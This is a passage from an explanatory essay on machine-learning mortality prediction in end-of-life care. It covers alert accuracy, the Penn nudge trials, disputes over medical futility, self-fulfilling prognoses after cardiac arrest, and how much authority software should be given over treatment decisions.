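Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will die within 180 days. At a middle threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 70%, so it flags 70 of the 100 who will die. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 810 of the 900 survivors unflagged and flags the other 90. The clinic gets 160 alerts, and the positive predictive value is 70 ÷ 160, or 44%. The table shows how this invented model might perform at three thresholds.

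| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Deaths missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 70% | 90 | 270 | 10 | 25% |
| Middle | 70% | 90% | 70 | 90 | 30 | 44% |
| High | 40% | 98% | 40 | 18 | 60 | 69% |

The positive predictive value also depends on how many patients are dying. If only 20 of the 1,000 were going to die, the middle threshold would produce 14 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the value would fall to 12.5%. A hospital that buys a model therefore can't assume the seller's figures will hold for its own patients.

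In *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) tested a model sold by Epic, a maker of health record software, on Stanford patients with metastatic cancer. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.86 for cancer patients, but at Stanford it was 0.73. The positive predictive value was higher than Epic had reported (38% against 25%), because 23% of the Stanford patients died within a year, compared with about 1.5% of the people in the group Epic used to develop the model.

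Stanford's own model did better, with an AUC of 0.82. The paper gives its positive predictive value as 65%. That can't be right, because 65% of the 484 patients the model flagged would be 315, and only 297 patients died. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply a value of about 46%.

Whether 90 false alerts are acceptable depends on what the clinic does with them. If each leads to a half-hour conversation, they take up 45 hours of clinicians' time. Some patients will be upset, and doctors who see too many doubtful alerts may start ignoring them. But the time isn't wasted, because the patients still have cancer and discussing their priorities can be useful at any stage.

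If the clinic responded to alerts by giving less treatment, and one in ten of the 90 patients with false alerts needed that treatment to survive, nine people would die because of false alerts. With 70 true alerts and 90 false ones, a response does more good than harm only if the benefit to each dying patient is at least 1.3 times the harm to each survivor. A conversation should pass that test easily. Even a true alert is no reason to withhold treatment from someone who wants it. In an editorial described by Physician's Weekly, Kang and colleagues note that about half of the patients flagged at Penn's 40% threshold lived longer than 180 days, and suggest that clinicians may prefer cautious responses such as conversations.

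Deaths that the model fails to predict matter too, especially if doctors take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The model might well have missed the woman on the ventilator. If her records contained no serious diagnosis, her score would probably have been low until the day her heart stopped. Alerts therefore can't replace offering planning to everyone, as the American Medical Association advises.

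### The trials at Penn

In 2019 Penn tested the alerts in nine cancer clinics with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually receives the intervention, in random order. All the clinics spent the first four weeks under usual care. Two of the eight clinic groups then switched to the alerts, followed by two more every four weeks.

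All the clinicians had already been trained in these conversations and were getting weekly emails about how many they had held. After the switch, a new email compared each clinician's recent total with those of colleagues. It linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week with the highest predicted risks, excluding anyone below 10%. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician also got a text message suggesting the conversation, unless they had opted out. Behavioural economists call such prompts nudges, because they make an action more likely without requiring it.

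Clinicians documented a conversation at 3.6% of high-risk patients' visits under usual care and at 15.2% after the switch to predictions with emails and texts. Across all patients, the rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. The trial could not separate the effect of the predictions from that of the messages. Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis.

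*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the increase lasted when the clinics were followed to 40 weeks, with 20,506 patients in the trial by then. The rate of conversations for high-risk visits was 3.4% before the switch and 13.5% after it. Among patients who died, the share with a documented conversation rose from 19.5% to 31.4%, so more than two-thirds still had none documented.

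In the longer study, the share of dying patients who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The estimated odds of such treatment, adjusted for clinic and time period, fell by 75%.

That estimate warrants caution. In the unadjusted figures, the odds fell by only about 30%. The adjusted odds ratio for all patients (0.25) is also lower than the ratios for flagged patients (0.37) and unflagged patients (0.84), which suggests that it depends heavily on the statistical model. Among flagged patients, the group the texts were about, the rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, a change that was not statistically significant. Once the last clinics had switched, none remained under usual care for comparison.

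Other outcomes barely changed. About 12% of patients died in hospital in both periods, and about 16% spent time in intensive care in their last 30 days. Roughly 60% enrolled in hospice, and their stays were not significantly longer.

Penn kept the alerts, and *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether further nudges would help. All 4,450 patients in the trial had a predicted risk of death of at least 10%, and all their clinicians continued to get the reminder texts. The researchers randomly assigned 66 clinical teams either to receive weekly comparisons with their peers or to receive none. Separately, they randomly assigned patients to receive either no survey or a three-question survey before their visit, meant to prepare them for the conversation.

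Within six months, 11.2% of patients in the group with reminder texts alone had a documented conversation. Adding either nudge raised this only to 11.5%, and adding both raised it to 14.1%. The main result was a ratio of hazard ratios of 1.55. A hazard ratio here compares how quickly patients in two groups had their first documented conversation. It was 0.95 for the clinician nudge and 0.99 for the patient nudge. If the nudges had worked independently, the hazard ratio for both together would have been 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The actual hazard ratio was 1.55 times as high, or about 1.46.

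The share of patients who had a conversation differed by 2.9 percentage points; the 55% figure does not mean that 55% more patients had one. The result was only just statistically significant (*P* = 0.049, confidence interval 1.00 to 2.40). The researchers also chose to split their analysis at 50 days after seeing the groups diverge at that point, which weakens a borderline result. The combined nudges did not significantly change referrals to palliative care or the rate of aggressive treatment near death. More than 80% of these high-risk patients still had no documented conversation.

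### How much the prediction contributes

A better forecast may not be enough to change what doctors do. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 oncologists three fictional cases of advanced lung cancer, first without and then with a survival estimate from a hypothetical algorithm. The share of accurate prognoses rose by about 21 percentage points from 55%, but the oncologists' recommendations about advance care planning and palliative care hardly changed.

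A trial with real patients supports the same conclusion. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* describes 76 people with failing kidney transplants. Half of their doctors could see a predicted risk of losing the transplant within a year. With the prediction, 39% of patients reported a conversation about their later treatment options, compared with 40% without it. Nobody sent the doctors a reminder, and few seem to have used the tool much. The trial was small and wasn't about predicting death, but it suggests that much of the effect at Penn came from its texts and emails.

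Even an active alert may mainly change which clinician documents a planning conversation. *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) found that hospital doctors who received alerts documented a conversation with 34.7% of their high-risk patients, compared with 19.6% for doctors who received none. When notes by any clinician were counted, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. With only 314 patients, the trial could have missed a modest gain.

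*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of nudges to clinicians and combined 37 of the studies in a meta-analysis. The nudges ranged from posters to electronic alerts and often involved no machine learning. After two studies with extreme results were removed, nudges multiplied the odds of a documented discussion by 3.30. In randomised trials alone, they multiplied the odds by 2.20, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 20%. Nudges on their own had a smaller effect (odds ratio 1.89) than nudges combined with measures such as training or better note templates (4.03).

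The effect varied widely between programmes. The 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the effect of a new programme, ran from 0.55 to 19.60, so a hospital could adopt such a programme and see no benefit. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias, and 47 of the 51 studies came from the United States. The evidence supports the conclusion that prompts usually produce more notes, but a hospital elsewhere would need to measure its own results.

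### From a note to the care a patient wanted

Penn counted a conversation only when a clinician filled in a particular template in the record, so the count would include a hurried conversation recorded there but miss a thoughtful one written up elsewhere. Poco and colleagues found only two studies that measured the quality of communication. Both reported an improvement, but two studies are little evidence for a practice now spreading through hospitals.

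The trials of prompted conversations also did not test whether patients got the care they wanted. Researchers would have to ask patients about their wishes, ask again as their wishes changed, and compare the answers with the treatment the patients received. An earlier randomised trial of the conversation guide that Penn uses found less anxiety and depression among patients but, as Manz and colleagues acknowledge, did not show that care matched patients' goals any better.

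Less treatment near death is a poor substitute for that measure. In Takvorian and colleagues' survey, 62% of the patients who responded were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. Some would change their minds after an honest talk about what "everything" involves, but for the rest, late chemotherapy might be what they had asked for. A hospital that judged its alerts by how much late treatment they prevented would count that chemotherapy as a failure.

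Length of stay has a similar flaw, because a patient can leave hospital sooner by recovering or by dying. The University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department (Penn DBEI) describes a trial in which intensive care staff treating ventilated patients with chronic serious illness received electronic prompts to discuss prognosis and offer comfort-focused care. The trial's main outcome was length of hospital stay, which the prompts did not shorten. It would matter more to the woman's family whether the staff had explained her prospects clearly and asked what she would have wanted.

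Another Penn trial, which Syfrah (2022) lists with a target of 18,884 hospital patients and a completion date of May 2026, measures days spent alive and out of hospital over six months. An early death at least doesn't improve the result, but days in hospital don't count, even for patients who would rather be there than at home.

An alert meant only to start a conversation may also affect treatment more directly. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) found that hospital doctors who agreed with a mortality alert were much more likely to document patients' goals, refer them to palliative care and change their resuscitation status. The doctors may have agreed most often about the sickest patients. But if the alert itself makes a doctor more pessimistic before the patient has spoken, a false alert does more harm than wasting half an hour.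 Hospitals should therefore check how treatment changes for flagged patients who survive.

### Patients' distress and what to tell them

*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 oncologists, nurses and social workers before a New York hospital system introduced its own model for predicting death within six months. Most welcomed the idea but worried that a prediction could take away hope or depress patients who were not ready to face it. One oncologist said many patients come to accept their decline gradually, and did not want to "disturb the peace". The clinicians also warned against relying too heavily on the prediction, particularly when new treatments could make it out of date.

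A social worker saw a benefit for some Chinese immigrant patients, who ask how long they have so that they can prepare their funerals and see relatives. The model is only limited help with that question, because a 35% risk of dying within six months gives no date and means the patient will probably live longer than that.

There is little direct evidence on distress. Only eight of the 2,267 patients whom Takvorian and colleagues assigned to the survey reported concerns, and 88% of those who answered wanted "all the details" from their care team. But almost half did not answer, and they may be the patients who least wanted to know. The long-term Penn study did not measure distress. The kidney trial found no difference in distress, but it had so few patients and so little use of the tool that it could easily have missed one.

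It is harder to decide whether to tell a patient that an algorithm prompted the conversation. Penn's ethics board waived individual consent for both trials because it judged the risk minimal, and the list that clinicians saw described the patients only as people "who may benefit" from a conversation. One reason to tell her is that the hospital has used her records to estimate when she will die, and she may feel deceived if she finds out later. But saying "the computer flagged you" reveals a prognosis, which she may have chosen not to hear.

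A hospital can avoid most of this conflict by telling every patient in advance that it uses software to help decide when to offer these conversations, and that anyone may ask for one or decline. *‘It’s given us the opportunity’* describes a British programme that already does something similar without an algorithm. Clinicians choose patients by asking themselves whether they would be surprised if the person died within a year, then give each patient an information sheet and an invitation the patient can refuse.

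An invitation might still alarm patients if only those at high risk received one, but at Penn about 60% of the conversations after the switch took place at visits by patients below the 10% threshold. A doctor there could truthfully say that the clinic has these talks with many people. If a patient asks whether the software flagged her, the doctor should tell her, and can add that about two-thirds of flagged patients were still alive when the trial ended.

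## Futility, withdrawal of treatment and predictions that make themselves true

A wrong forecast usually does little harm if it leads only to a conversation, but it matters much more when doctors use it to decide that treatment is futile and should stop. Suppose a model gives the woman on the ventilator a 2% chance of regaining consciousness. Her daughter might accept that estimate and want to stop the ventilator, while her husband might accept it too but want to continue because two in every hundred such patients wake up.

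### What a forecast can and cannot settle

Sinead Prince and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, describe two concepts of futility. Under the quantitative concept, treatment is futile when its net benefit is too unlikely or too small. Under the qualitative concept, it is futile when the quality of the life it would preserve is too low. For example, surgery could clear a permanently unconscious patient's blocked bowel but would not restore consciousness.

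Rationing is a separate reason to stop treatment. The treatment might help, but it costs too much or somebody else needs the bed more. Doctors sometimes tell a family that treatment is futile when the main reason for stopping is its cost. All three reasons combine a factual question with a value judgment.

| Reason for stopping | What a model could estimate | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
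| Quantitative futility | Her chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment continues | How small a chance is too small |
| Qualitative futility | How well she would think, move and communicate, and perhaps how she would have felt about that | Whether such a life is acceptable, and whose view counts |
| Rationing | The cost and likely benefit of treating her, compared with treating others | How to share beds and money fairly |

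Any cut-off for quantitative futility is partly arbitrary, whether it is 1% or 0.01%. A patient who will otherwise die may reasonably want even a very small chance of survival. Sviri and colleagues note that some doctors now prefer the term "non-beneficial" treatment, which they define as treatment that is unlikely to bring meaningful clinical benefit and exposes the patient to harm. This term is less blunt than "futile", but people still have to decide what counts as "unlikely" and "meaningful".

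A forecast can also contain a hidden value judgment. Researchers who study recovery after cardiac arrest usually divide outcomes into good and poor. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) counts patients who leave hospital conscious but dependent on others as having a good outcome, because most improve over the following months. Many other studies count dependence as a poor outcome. A model trained on that definition could report a 90% risk of a poor outcome for someone who will probably wake up and recognise her family.

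That definition isn't unreasonable, since Sviri and colleagues cite a survey in which most seriously ill patients said they would refuse treatment that left them severely impaired. But the husband and daughter need to know which definition the model uses before they can interpret its prediction for her.

### How AI might help in a dispute

Sviri and colleagues cite a study in which, for roughly a third of intensive care patients, clinicians disagreed with the patients or their surrogates about whether treatment was appropriate. Prince and colleagues think AI could help even though nobody has settled which concept of futility is correct. Hospitals already decide when treatment is futile, so better information could improve those decisions whichever concept a hospital uses.

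One suggestion is a tool that lists where the family and the doctors agree, where they disagree, and which of their beliefs are factually wrong. A husband might think that most patients in his wife's condition wake up, or a doctor might have sounded more certain than the evidence allows. Once such mistakes were corrected, any disagreement that remained would be about values.

The evidence for this is thin, and some of the precedents come from law. For example, a program called Family Winner asks divorcing couples how much they value each item in dispute and then proposes a division. This method may not suit decisions about a ventilator, which can't be divided, and critics say such tools deal poorly with emotion.

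Using AI to improve prognosis is more straightforward. If a hospital has already agreed on a chance of recovery below which doctors may stop treatment, more accurate estimates of patients' chances would make its decisions more reliable, though they would not show that the hospital had chosen the right cut-off.

Prince and colleagues knew of no model for rationing that estimates both cost and effectiveness. They suggest that software could rank patients by cost and by chance of success, then multiply the two ranks. This would discard important information about how much patients differ. Patients with chances of 50% and 49% would be one rank apart, and so would patients with chances of 49% and 5% if nobody fell between them.

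They also propose surveying local people about end-of-life treatment and using a model to compare a family's request with the range of local opinion. A doctor might learn that a request he finds strange is quite common. But a request can be rare because the family belongs to a small religious minority, and rarity alone doesn't make it unreasonable.

Prince and colleagues attach three conditions to this: the AI should be at least as accurate as current practice, developers should test it on local patients, and its output should inform the decision without determining it. They accept that a model could add a third side to a dispute and may be unable to explain its answer. They reply that doctors can't always explain their judgments either, and that greater accuracy may sometimes be worth some loss of transparency. This reply is weaker in futility disputes than elsewhere in medicine because,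 as they point out, a lack of transparency is one of the main causes of these disputes.

The accuracy condition is the hardest to meet. Testing a prediction's accuracy means comparing it with what would have happened if treatment had continued, which no one can observe once treatment is withdrawn.

### How a prediction makes itself true

Suppose a hospital gives full treatment to everyone in a coma after cardiac arrest. A model labels 100 of these patients promising and another 100 hopeless. Eighty of the promising patients recover, as do 20 of the hopeless ones, so the model's prediction for the hopeless group is right 80% of the time.

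The hospital then starts to withdraw treatment from patients labelled hopeless. The next 200 patients are just like the first, but now all 100 in the hopeless group die. The table shows what happens to the model's measured performance. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, counts each tie as half a correct ranking.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withdrawn from the "hopeless" |
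|---|---|---|
| Recoveries in the promising group | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Recoveries in the hopeless group | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Accuracy in the hopeless group | 80% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Total recoveries | 100 | 80 |

The model has improved by both measures, although 20 patients died because it was used and nobody at the hospital can tell which 20. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction transformative if it changed the outcome, as for these 20, and operative if the patient would have had a poor outcome anyway, as for the other 80. Both kinds of death look the same in the records, so even the correct predictions are not evidence that the model works.

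If the model instead wrongly gives a patient a good prognosis, doctors continue treatment and see that she doesn't recover. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls this kind of feedback an error signal and points out that self-fulfilling predictions never produce one. A hospital can therefore learn that it has been too optimistic, but not that it has been too pessimistic.

The error can then grow. A doctor who has watched 100 out of 100 such patients die will be more confident about the next one. If developers retrain the model on the new records, it will estimate the chance of recovery for the group judged hopeless at 0% instead of 20%. This cycle can start without AI, but widely used software could spread one hospital's mistake to many others.

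The same process can make the effects of unequal treatment look like a medical difference between groups. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups would recover with full treatment, but doctors withdraw it early from a random half of one group, and those patients die. The records will show a recovery rate of 10% in that group and 20% in the other. A model could reproduce those rates, and doctors who relied on it would have a new reason to withdraw treatment early from the group with the lower rate. Removing group membership from the data may not help, because other variables, such as a particular illness, can be correlated with it.

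Differences between countries could have a similar effect. Sviri and colleagues describe a study of 5,021 intensive care patients aged 80 or over in 21 European countries. Doctors limited treatment more often in Northern Europe than in the south and east. When they withdrew treatment, 93% of patients died within 30 days. A model trained on northern records could therefore predict a higher risk of death from the same illness than one trained on southern records.

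### When a harmful model still looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this can happen in a simple case. A hospital that has been treating either everyone or no one adopts a model based on one yes-or-no feature, and then treats only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

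Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good forecast. Using the model harms patients if the treatment was helping the group that no longer gets it. If the treatment helps both groups, the AUC will stay the same or rise, because the patients with the worse forecast now do even worse. The proof excludes cases where everyone in a group has the same outcome, as in the invented hospital, but the arithmetic there gives the same result.

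Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy before the hospital adopted it. A model can therefore perform very well on past records, including records from other hospitals, and still do harm. In simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the two groups' responses to treatment didn't differ greatly.

One medical example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects, so it gives radiotherapy only to those a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore treats the patients who benefit least, while those who would have benefited more die sooner, as the model predicted.

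A model's AUC can also rise when its use helps patients. If a hospital that previously treated no one starts giving a helpful treatment to patients with a good forecast, the AUC rises because those patients do better. If a hospital instead uses a model to find high-risk patients and gives them extra treatment that works, the AUC falls because some of the predicted deaths don't happen. A hospital that dropped the model because its AUC fell would lose that benefit.

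Their other main result concerns calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for every group of patients either treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome. For example, if 20% of a group recover with treatment, as the model predicts, and 20% still recover after doctors withdraw it, the treatment wasn't helping them recover.

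Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That conclusion is slightly too strong for end-of-life care, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Stopping a ventilator that couldn't have saved a patient leaves the survival rate unchanged, but it may spare her days of discomfort that she would have refused.

Good calibration can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose doctors already withdraw treatment from every patient in a group they consider hopeless, and none recover. A model trained on their records would predict a 0% recovery rate for that group. If doctors kept withdrawing treatment, the model would remain perfectly calibrated, even if some of those patients could have recovered with treatment.

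Given these results, a hospital that finds its model poorly calibrated should check whether treatment has changed before updating the model. In the invented hospital, checking calibration would have revealed a problem, because the original records implied 20 recoveries in the hopeless group and there were none. The usual update would then have lowered the model's prediction to 0%, restoring the calibration but hiding the harm.

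Hospitals therefore need to track who receives treatment, for how long, and how many patients survive in each important group. Comparing these figures before and after a hospital adopts a model can still mislead, because other aspects of care change too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

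The theory is a limited guide to real hospitals, which rarely treat everyone alike or follow a threshold mechanically. A change in AUC can't by itself show whether a particular model has done harm, but it is a reason to look at what happened to the patients.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

This problem is especially serious for patients like the woman on the ventilator. *Part 11*, the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on care after cardiac arrest, states that most deaths from brain injury in these patients follow a decision to withdraw life support because doctors predict a poor neurological outcome. It adds that self-fulfilling predictions affect many of the studies on which such forecasts are based.

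Elmer and colleagues tried to estimate how many of these patients might have recovered. They used a Pittsburgh registry of 2,391 people who were unresponsive after resuscitation between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 of them, the result of full treatment was uncertain. Of these, 867 had died after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have withheld some treatments.

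Small groups of experts, from an international pool of 38, reviewed each case, including brain scans and EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or higher, and in 16% all the experts reviewing the case did.

The study shows how uncertain the forecasts were. In 48% of cases the experts' estimates fell on both sides of the 1% line, so a family could have heard that there was no realistic hope or that there was some, depending on which expert they met. The 64% figure doesn't show that most of these patients would have lived, since the median estimate was below 1% and the experts all estimated a chance of at least 10% in only 18 cases.

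The experts also knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment. Without their judgments, the share of the whole group with the potential for a good outcome could be anywhere from 26%, if every uncertain patient would have done badly, to 86%, if every one would have done well.

The timing of withdrawal is more worrying than the experts' estimates. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. Some of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn early might also have woken later if it had continued.

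Guidelines try to prevent this by telling doctors to wait and to use several tests. Resuscitation Council UK bases its advice on the *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025). Doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the heartbeat returns and make sure that sedatives are not causing the coma. They can then consider a poor outcome likely if at least two of these signs are present:

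- neither the pupils nor the corneas respond when tested
- the brain's cortex shows no response to electrical stimulation of a nerve in either arm
- the EEG shows a highly abnormal pattern
- the blood contains a high level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- continuous muscle jerks began within the first 72 hours
- a scan shows widespread brain injury

When the results don't point clearly either way, the European guidelines call the outcome indeterminate and recommend longer observation, as *The neurological phoenix* explains. Resuscitation Council UK also tells doctors to keep discussions about withdrawing treatment separate from the assessment of prognosis. The American Heart Association starts its 72-hour count once the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped. For patients treated with cooling, that usually means at least five days,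 a point the woman has only just reached.

Doctors don't always follow this advice. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review covering several kinds of severe brain injury, found that withdrawal often happened within days of admission despite acknowledged uncertainty. It also mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to arrange organ donation.

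Even the error rates of established tests are uncertain. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that in most studies, no patient whose cortex failed to respond to nerve stimulation had a good outcome. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for the same kind of test. Technical faults and different definitions could explain some of the gap, but withdrawal of treatment could also have hidden errors in the studies that found none.

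### New models trained on old decisions

Researchers are developing more AI models for these patients. *Toward a Universal Map of EEG* describes a model that tracks changes in a patient's EEG. Its developers used it to predict the outcomes of 576 people after cardiac arrest. *Prognostic value of machine learning for brain computed tomography* pooled studies of software that reads brain scans and found that the software may predict poor outcomes better than manual measurement. *NeuroECG* (2026) describes a model intended to predict neurological outcome from heart recordings, without an EEG.

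The EEG model illustrates the problem with the labels. Its developers tested how well it separated patients with good outcomes from patients who died. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from some of those who died, the model may partly have been predicting the doctors' decisions. Doctors commonly use the EEG to make those decisions. If they withdrew treatment because of a pattern they mistakenly considered hopeless, that pattern would look like an excellent predictor of death.

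Hiding the new model's output from doctors doesn't fully solve this. Mertens and colleagues explain that doctors still act on older tests, so a false alarm from an older test can lead to a death that then counts as a correct prediction by the new model. Many studies don't even hide their results from doctors. In one review Mertens and colleagues cite, only nine of 73 studies reported that the treating doctors hadn't seen them.

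*Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, a study from an Australian and New Zealand registry, followed 69 patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. Of these, 68 died in hospital, a result that would look much the same whether the prognoses were right or wrong. Wieske, Hoogland and colleagues report in *Changes in diagnostic and care trajectories following use of continuous EEG monitoring* that continuous EEG led to more correct predictions, but warn that self-fulfilling predictions may have influenced their findings.

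Some tools could also add pressure to decide early. *Artificial intelligence applied to post-resuscitation ECGs for early prognostication* describes a model trained on heart recordings from more than 30 hospitals, taken after the heartbeat had returned. The paper describes the model as cheap and usable without trained staff. A forecast in the first hours might help doctors decide where to send a patient. But once a pessimistic forecast is in the patient's record, it could affect how hard doctors try during the days when guidelines recommend waiting.

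### Getting better evidence

Researchers can study patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and had no life-sustaining treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, defined as no worse than moderate disability.

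A single warning sign sometimes wrongly predicted a poor outcome. Of the patients who later did well, five of the 29 tested in the first week had absent pupil and corneal reflexes, and two of the 19 tested that week had a highly abnormal EEG. But no patient with at least two warning signs within 14 days did well. Repeated checks of how patients responded to sights, sounds and touch improved the predictions further.

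This is some of the best available support for combining tests, but it comes from a small group. Even if all 33 patients who did well had undergone enough tests, the true error rate could be as high as about 9% without any errors appearing among them. Doctors and families also knew the test results and could withdraw treatment after four weeks. The study excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn earlier. Their test results looked at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes, so it is less likely, but still possible, that many of them would have recovered.

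Other studies come from countries where law or culture makes withdrawal of treatment rare. Elmer and colleagues warn that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die. Hospitals there may also differ from those elsewhere, so a model developed there would need testing again before doctors used it in London or Salt Lake City.

A cheaper option is to correct the existing data. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This can introduce a new error, because the patients who kept their treatment probably differed from those who didn't. Suppose doctors continue treating 45 of the 100 patients labelled hopeless, and 13 of them (29%) recover. An estimate that ignored the other 55 would put the whole group's chance of recovery with treatment at 29%, when the true figure is 20%.

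Causal modelling tries to estimate what would have happened to everyone if treatment had continued. Suppose that 40 of the 100 patients were under 70. Doctors kept treating 30 of them, and 12 recovered (40%). Doctors kept treating 15 of the 60 older patients, and one recovered (about 7%). Applying these rates to all patients in each age group gives 16 recoveries among the younger patients and four among the older ones, for the correct total of 20.

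The correction works only if doctors' decisions within each age group were unrelated to the patients' prospects, or if the data include whatever else influenced those decisions. A doctor's impression that someone "looks bad" may not be in the records. The method also requires that some patients of every kind continued treatment. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from all 60 older patients, the data could not show how many would have recovered with it.

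More elaborate statistics don't remove this difficulty. *Stepwise Fine and Gray* (2025) uses a competing-risks model, which handles outcomes that rule each other out, such as waking and dying, for comatose patients after cardiac arrest. Such a model can estimate how often each outcome occurs under current practice, but to estimate what would happen without withdrawal, researchers still need to make assumptions about the patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Elmer and colleagues hope expert judgments like the ones they collected could fill this gap, though they say it is still unclear how best to combine those judgments.

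Delaying withdrawal of treatment produces better evidence from the start, and at least one trial now requires it. The protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* doesn't let doctors withdraw treatment on the basis of an expected poor recovery until after a formal assessment, at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. An outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the assessment and gives no advice about withdrawal. Doctors can stop treatment earlier for other reasons, such as an advance directive or irreversible failure of several organs. STEPCARE, the larger trial to which this protocol belongs, also includes a prediction study that checks how patients are doing after six months, described in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*.

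These rules reduce early mistakes, but a prediction made on day four can still make itself true. Waiting much longer can also do serious harm. After a year in the German study, 33 patients had done well and 25 were alive with moderately severe or severe disability. Some of the 25 may have been glad to be alive, and others may have been in the condition they most feared. Mertens and colleagues conclude that doctors can't ethically continue treatment merely to test a prediction when there is credible evidence that the patient will do badly.

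A short delay is easier to justify because it gives the patient herself a better chance of an accurate prognosis. A clear refusal should still override it. If the woman's family found a valid directive refusing ventilation in her situation, the need for better data would not justify keeping her on the ventilator.

Randomised trials of the models would test whether patients do better when their doctors can see the forecast. Researchers would need to measure survival, disability and whether treatment matched what patients had wanted. Survival alone wouldn't show whether a model that led to more deaths was doing harm or helping doctors respect more refusals of treatment.

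Until such trials exist, the woman's doctors can ask the developers of any model how many patients with a score like hers continued treatment, for how long, and what happened to them. If 200 such patients died, but doctors had withdrawn treatment from 195 of them, the evidence that she will not recover comes from only the other five.

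## How much may be left to the machine

Even if a forecast were based on patients who kept their treatment, the hospital would still have to decide how much software may do with the forecast. A system can inform people, recommend an option, make a decision or carry one out. The table gives an example of each for the woman on the ventilator.

| Level | Example in her case | What would justify allowing it |
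|---|---|---|
| Informing | Software reports her chance of waking, or finds an old message about ventilators | Accuracy for patients like her, with the uncertainty stated |
| Recommending | Software advises another week of ventilation | Evidence that people decide better with the advice, and a clear account of how it weighs survival against disability |
| Deciding | A hospital rule ends ventilation whenever her score falls below a cut-off | Agreement that the rule's value judgment is right for her, a named person who answers for it, and a chance to appeal first |
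| Acting | Software adjusts or stops the ventilator | Reliable performance, and time to notice and reverse a mistake |

The hospital's rules matter as much as the software. A doctor can weigh a forecast of 2% alongside the brain scans, but if hospital policy is to end treatment below 3%, the forecast determines the decision. Rid and Wendler's strong default also comes close to leaving the decision to the software, since a preference predictor's answer stands unless there are compelling reasons against it.

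Letting a machine act can be a smaller step than letting it decide. An infusion pump acts all day within limits a nurse has set. Software that adjusted the woman's oxygen in the same way would have a target staff can measure, and they could correct a mistake within minutes. If it ended her ventilation, they would have no such target and perhaps no time to reverse it.

### The case for more machine authority

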